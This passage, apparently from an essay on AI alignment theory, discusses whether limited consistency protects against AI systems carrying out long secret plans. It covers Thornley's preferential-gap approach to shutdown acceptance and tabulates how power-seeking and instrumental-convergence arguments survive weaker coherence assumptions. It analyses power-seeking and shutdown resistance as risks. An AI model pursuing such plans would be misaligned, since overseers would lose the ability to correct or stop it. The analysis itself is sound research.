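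In the discussion of *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of the researchers who measured error-incoherence agreed that some of their writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

Limited consistency gives some protection against long secret plans. A system that often loses track of what it is doing will seldom finish one, and its abandoned attempts may alert people. But developers who train systems for long tasks are trying to reduce this kind of error, so the protection should weaken as the systems improve.

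Thornley's proposal relies on one particular preferential gap, not on inconsistency in general. A gap between law and music, for example, would not help make a system accept shutdown.

| Argument | Assumption about coherence | If utility is bounded | If goals are satiable | If consistency is limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental convergence | An agent that pursues a goal; strict maximisation when gains are tiny | Survives, but the agent takes fewer gambles for resources | Survives while the goal is unmet or insecure | Survives wherever the agent pursues a goal reliably |
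| Power-seeking theorem | Perfect maximisation in the original version | Survives unchanged | Weaker if many outcomes are good enough | Survives for noisy agents whose choices depend on expected utilities |
| Gallow's three biases | Perfect maximisation | Survive unchanged | Weaker if many worlds are equally good | Unknown |
| Bales's version of the coherence argument | Pressure towards approximate maximisation | Survives unchanged | Survives unchanged | Survives, since it predicts only an approximation |
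| MIRI's steering argument | Consistent pursuit of a result; complete preferences in the button models | Survives | Survives if the agent has to guard its result | The point about obstacles survives, but the button models don't cover preferential gaps |
| Risk from one lasting goal | Reliable pursuit of that goal | Survives | Survives while the goal is unmet or insecure | Survives if the agent is consistent about that goal |
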